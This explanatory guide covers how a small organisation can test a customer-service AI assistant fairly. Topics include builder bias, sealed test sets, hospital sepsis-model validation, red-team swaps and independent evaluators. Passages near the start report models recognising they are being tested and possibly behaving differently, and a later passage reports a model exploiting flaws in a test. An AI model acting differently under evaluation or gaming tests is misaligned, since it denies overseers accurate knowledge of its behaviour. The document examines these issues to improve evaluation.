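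It is less clear whether small models act on these cues. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the reply reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. The models may become more careful when a prompt sounds serious, whether or not they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who edited the written reasoning of open-weight models to add or remove remarks about being tested. These edits had at most small effects on the models' answers.

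The problem is more pressing for the largest models. The safety lab Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its makers to remove an ability or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning showed clear signs of recognising a test in 52% of samples, though it still answered correctly. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

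For a 14-billion-parameter model answering questions about boilers, the risk that the model detects it is being tested is probably smaller than the risk of an unrepresentative sample. The obvious cues are also easy to remove. The test cases should be real messages, the invented tenants should have ordinary names instead of "Test User 3", and the test copy's system prompt shouldn't mention a test. The developer can also run 50 development cases with and without a line announcing a test and see whether the answers change.

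### How a builder's choices favour a pass

A developer's blind spots can affect both a system and its tests. Suppose the developer has never lived in a home with a prepayment meter. The prompt then has no advice for a tenant whose heating stopped because the meter ran out of credit, and the developer doesn't think to test for this. Sampling real tickets reduces the problem, because tenants choose what to write about. But the developer may still write the labels, the rubric and the list of attack goals, and a gap in any of those can hide a failure.

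Small decisions made after seeing the results can also turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the build gives 262 acceptable answers to the 300 sealed cases. The lower end of the Wilson interval is 83.1%, below the 85% mark. The developer rereads the 38 failures and decides that six were unfair, perhaps because the tickets were garbled or weren't about repairs. Without them, the score is 262 out of 294, the lower end is just over 85%, and the build passes.

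Each of the six exclusions might be reasonable, but nobody reread the 262 passes, which probably included some garbled tickets too. Removing six garbled passes as well would bring the lower end down to 84.7%, and the build would fail again. A developer can also turn a failing result into a passing one by loosening the rubric for borderline answers, or by testing until a build passes.

Scoring decisions can greatly change results, even when professional evaluators run the tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

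The developer also benefits if the assistant passes, having spent months on it and perhaps promised to deliver it by spring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points to companies that misled the public about safety, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. Those companies deceived people deliberately, whereas a developer at a housing association is more likely to be sincerely mistaken. Anthropic warns that if you read too much into a score, you can "delude yourself into thinking that you have made progress when you haven't".

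The repairs manager can't detect any of this from a report marked "passed". McCaslin and colleagues found the same problem in AI companies' published model reports, which often leave out basic details of how the companies ran their tests.

### Epic's figures and the hospitals' figures

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how developers' test results compare with independent ones. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to hospitals, also supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's first version. In 2021, a study of 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study used, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

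Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined this result with those of 21 other studies of Epic's models:

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
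| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |

All five outside averages are lower than Epic's own figures, but two are close, so a developer's result isn't always badly wrong. Bias is only one possible reason for the gaps. Epic tested each model at a few hospitals, and results varied widely between sites. In one study, the sepsis model's AUC was 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another. Patel and colleagues also list overfitting, different patients and changes over time as possible causes.

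*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the first version performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this resembles the leakage described earlier, in which an input gives away the answer.

The second version did much better, and this time the outside test broadly confirmed the developer's figures. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own patients. However, when the hospitals set the alerts to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

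That 60% also depends on an exclusion that Epic recommended, so the developer influenced the result even though outsiders ran the test. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour of evaluation and before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores were unreliable without one. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they counted as missed, the model would have caught 42–54% of all cases. A hospital that wants to know how many sepsis patients the model will help needs this lower figure, though the exclusion is defensible because a warning is of little use for a patient who is already ill on arrival.

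The association has one advantage over Epic because it tests the assistant on its own tenants, the kind of local test that Patel and colleagues recommend to hospitals. This avoids much of the error that comes from testing on one population and serving another, but not the error that comes from a builder choosing what to exclude.

### The case for testing your own system

Testing that relies on a company's own decisions is still worth doing, even though Anthropic has called it "insufficient", because a developer can run 100 cases overnight and find and fix a fault the next morning. An outside tester might take weeks to arrange and would see the assistant only when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests of leading models, which outsiders often ran only on the final version, shortly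 before release. Some of the worst problems arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally.

The developer also knows things that an outsider doesn't, such as that the window policy changed in April or that the booking system rejects flat numbers with letters. Outsiders can underestimate a system if they set it up badly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the surrounding software condensed earlier steps to save space. A tester whose software didn't do this would have underestimated the model.

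Outside testers are not always independent either. A testing company that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and one that sells security products has a reason to find problems.

It makes sense for the developer to run all the tests used to improve the assistant, and for someone else to control as much of the final test as possible.

### Independence a small team can afford

The quickest remedy is a dated plan. Before anyone opens the sealed file, the developer emails the repairs manager the pass marks, the rubric, the grounds for excluding a case and the number of attempts allowed. Researchers call this preregistration, and it takes about an hour. It would have settled the argument over the six unfair tickets, because the plan could have required someone to check all 300 cases for garbled text before the assistant answered any of them. It doesn't help if the plan is bad,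 so the manager needs to read it.

The next step is for someone other than the developer to write the labels and grade the answers. At four minutes a label and two minutes an answer, 300 cases take the repairs staff about 30 hours. That's a lot for a small team, but it addresses both the developer's blind spots and the temptation to be lenient. If staff can spare only ten hours, they should probably grade the answers and check a sample of the developer's labels.

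Graders can still be biased if they know that the developer's project depends on the result, or fear that the assistant will replace them. To make the grading blind, the developer can mix the assistant's answers with answers that phone staff wrote to similar messages, all in the same plain format. Graders may guess from the style who wrote each answer, but the developer can also compare the assistant's scores with the staff's on the same rubric.

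Two housing associations could attack each other's assistants, using copies loaded with invented tenant data. Before starting, each team should list its attack goals for the other's assistant without seeing the developer's list. Suppose the developer lists 20 goals, the visiting team lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer has then thought of two-thirds of the visiting team's goals. If it has thought of the same share of all worthwhile goals, there are about 30 in total (20 ÷ ⅔). The two lists contain 25 different goals, so about five are on neither. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams will have thought of the obvious goals.

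A swap takes each side perhaps 20 hours and costs no money. Each team might go easy on the other in return for the same favour, so they should agree to publish whatever they find.

Once the sealed cases have joined the development set, the association can publish them and the failures with personal details removed. Other people can then dispute a label or notice that nobody tested prepayment meters. However, future models may train on the published cases, and some failures would help an attacker. Attack details can stay private until the developer has fixed the fault.

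McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, STREAM, is a useful guide to what else to publish. They wrote it for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of it suits other tests too. This is how the association might use its six headings:

| STREAM heading | What the association could report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The harm each test is about, and the result that would have blocked release |
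| Test construction and grading | Where the 300 cases came from, who graded them, how often graders agreed, and one example with its answer |
| Model elicitation | The exact build, and which filters were on |
| Model performance | The score, its interval and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | How phone staff did on similar messages |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, whether the pass marks came first, and any disagreements |

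When a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM suggests showing it to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report. The other housing association could review the attacks and provide such a statement.

### A limited release

None of these remedies shows what will happen when tenants start using the assistant. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a new model first without showing doctors its predictions. The association could have the assistant draft replies in the background while staff answer tenants as usual. This puts nobody at risk but, like replaying old conversations, it mostly tests first replies.

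The association could then send one conversation in ten to the assistant, chosen at random. That's 30 a day, which staff can read in about an hour. After ten days they will have read 300, as many as in the sealed test. If the assistant fails seriously in 0.5% of conversations, there is a 78% chance (1 − 0.995^300) that at least one of the 300 will contain a serious failure. On average there would be 1.5 serious failures in that time, compared with 15 if the association had released the assistant to everyone. The plan should set out in advance what happens next. For example, after one confirmed serious failure, staff could take over all conversations until the developer has fixed the problem.

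These conversations also provide a check on the sealed test. Suppose staff accept 84% of the live answers, compared with 90% in the test. If the true rate hadn't changed, a gap that large in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time. The cause could be an unrepresentative sample, a lenient grader, a change in what tenants ask, or even a model that behaves differently in tests. If the same people grade both sets by the same rubric, the comparison can expose any of these problems, but it doesn't show which one is responsible.

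After a full release, staff could read 30 randomly chosen conversations a day, plus every one that mentions gas, water near electrics or a complaint about the assistant. The random sample shows whether quality is slipping, but on its own it would miss nine out of ten rare failures. Tenants therefore need an easy way to tell a person about a bad answer.

### Outside testing in late 2026

The AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Pilot came closer than any other current scheme for outside testing to what the association needs, because its specialist firms tested whole applications and not just models. One of those applications was CheckMate's volunteer-run service, so even small organisations can benefit from a specialist. A developer who can't afford one can still copy the methods in the pilot's published case studies.

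NIST's new programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), is less useful for now. It launched in July 2026 and tests models on data their developers have never seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it begins with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. The first phase accepts only a few outside models. NIST plans to add language tasks later, and those results might help a developer choose a base model. They wouldn't cover the association's documents, filters or booking tool, and NIST says a published result is not an endorsement.

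*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is free to use. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it does not cover red teaming or the interpretation of results. A small developer can still use its advice to keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final. It also recommends comparing a few results with the maker's published scores to catch errors in a self-hosted model's setup.

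The guidance suggests starting with 70–80% of cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With that split, the association would need at least 1,000 cases to get 300 sealed ones. According to the guidance, the absolute number matters more than the percentage, so a small developer should decide how many sealed cases the claim requires and tune on the rest.

The most ambitious arrangement, open only to the largest companies, is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its staff and systems. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the access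 is much narrower than OpenAI had promised. For instance, the assessors can't read internal messages, and OpenAI removes confidential information before they publish. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The association will never host evaluators from METR, but it can adopt the conditions that evaluators ask for. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks for evaluators who disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company, control what they publish and accept no payment that depends on their findings. If the association pays a student or a consultant to attack the assistant for two days, it can agree to all of these conditions in a one-page letter. It should also let the tester talk to the repairs staff without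 the developer present, since the staff may know about problems the developer doesn't.
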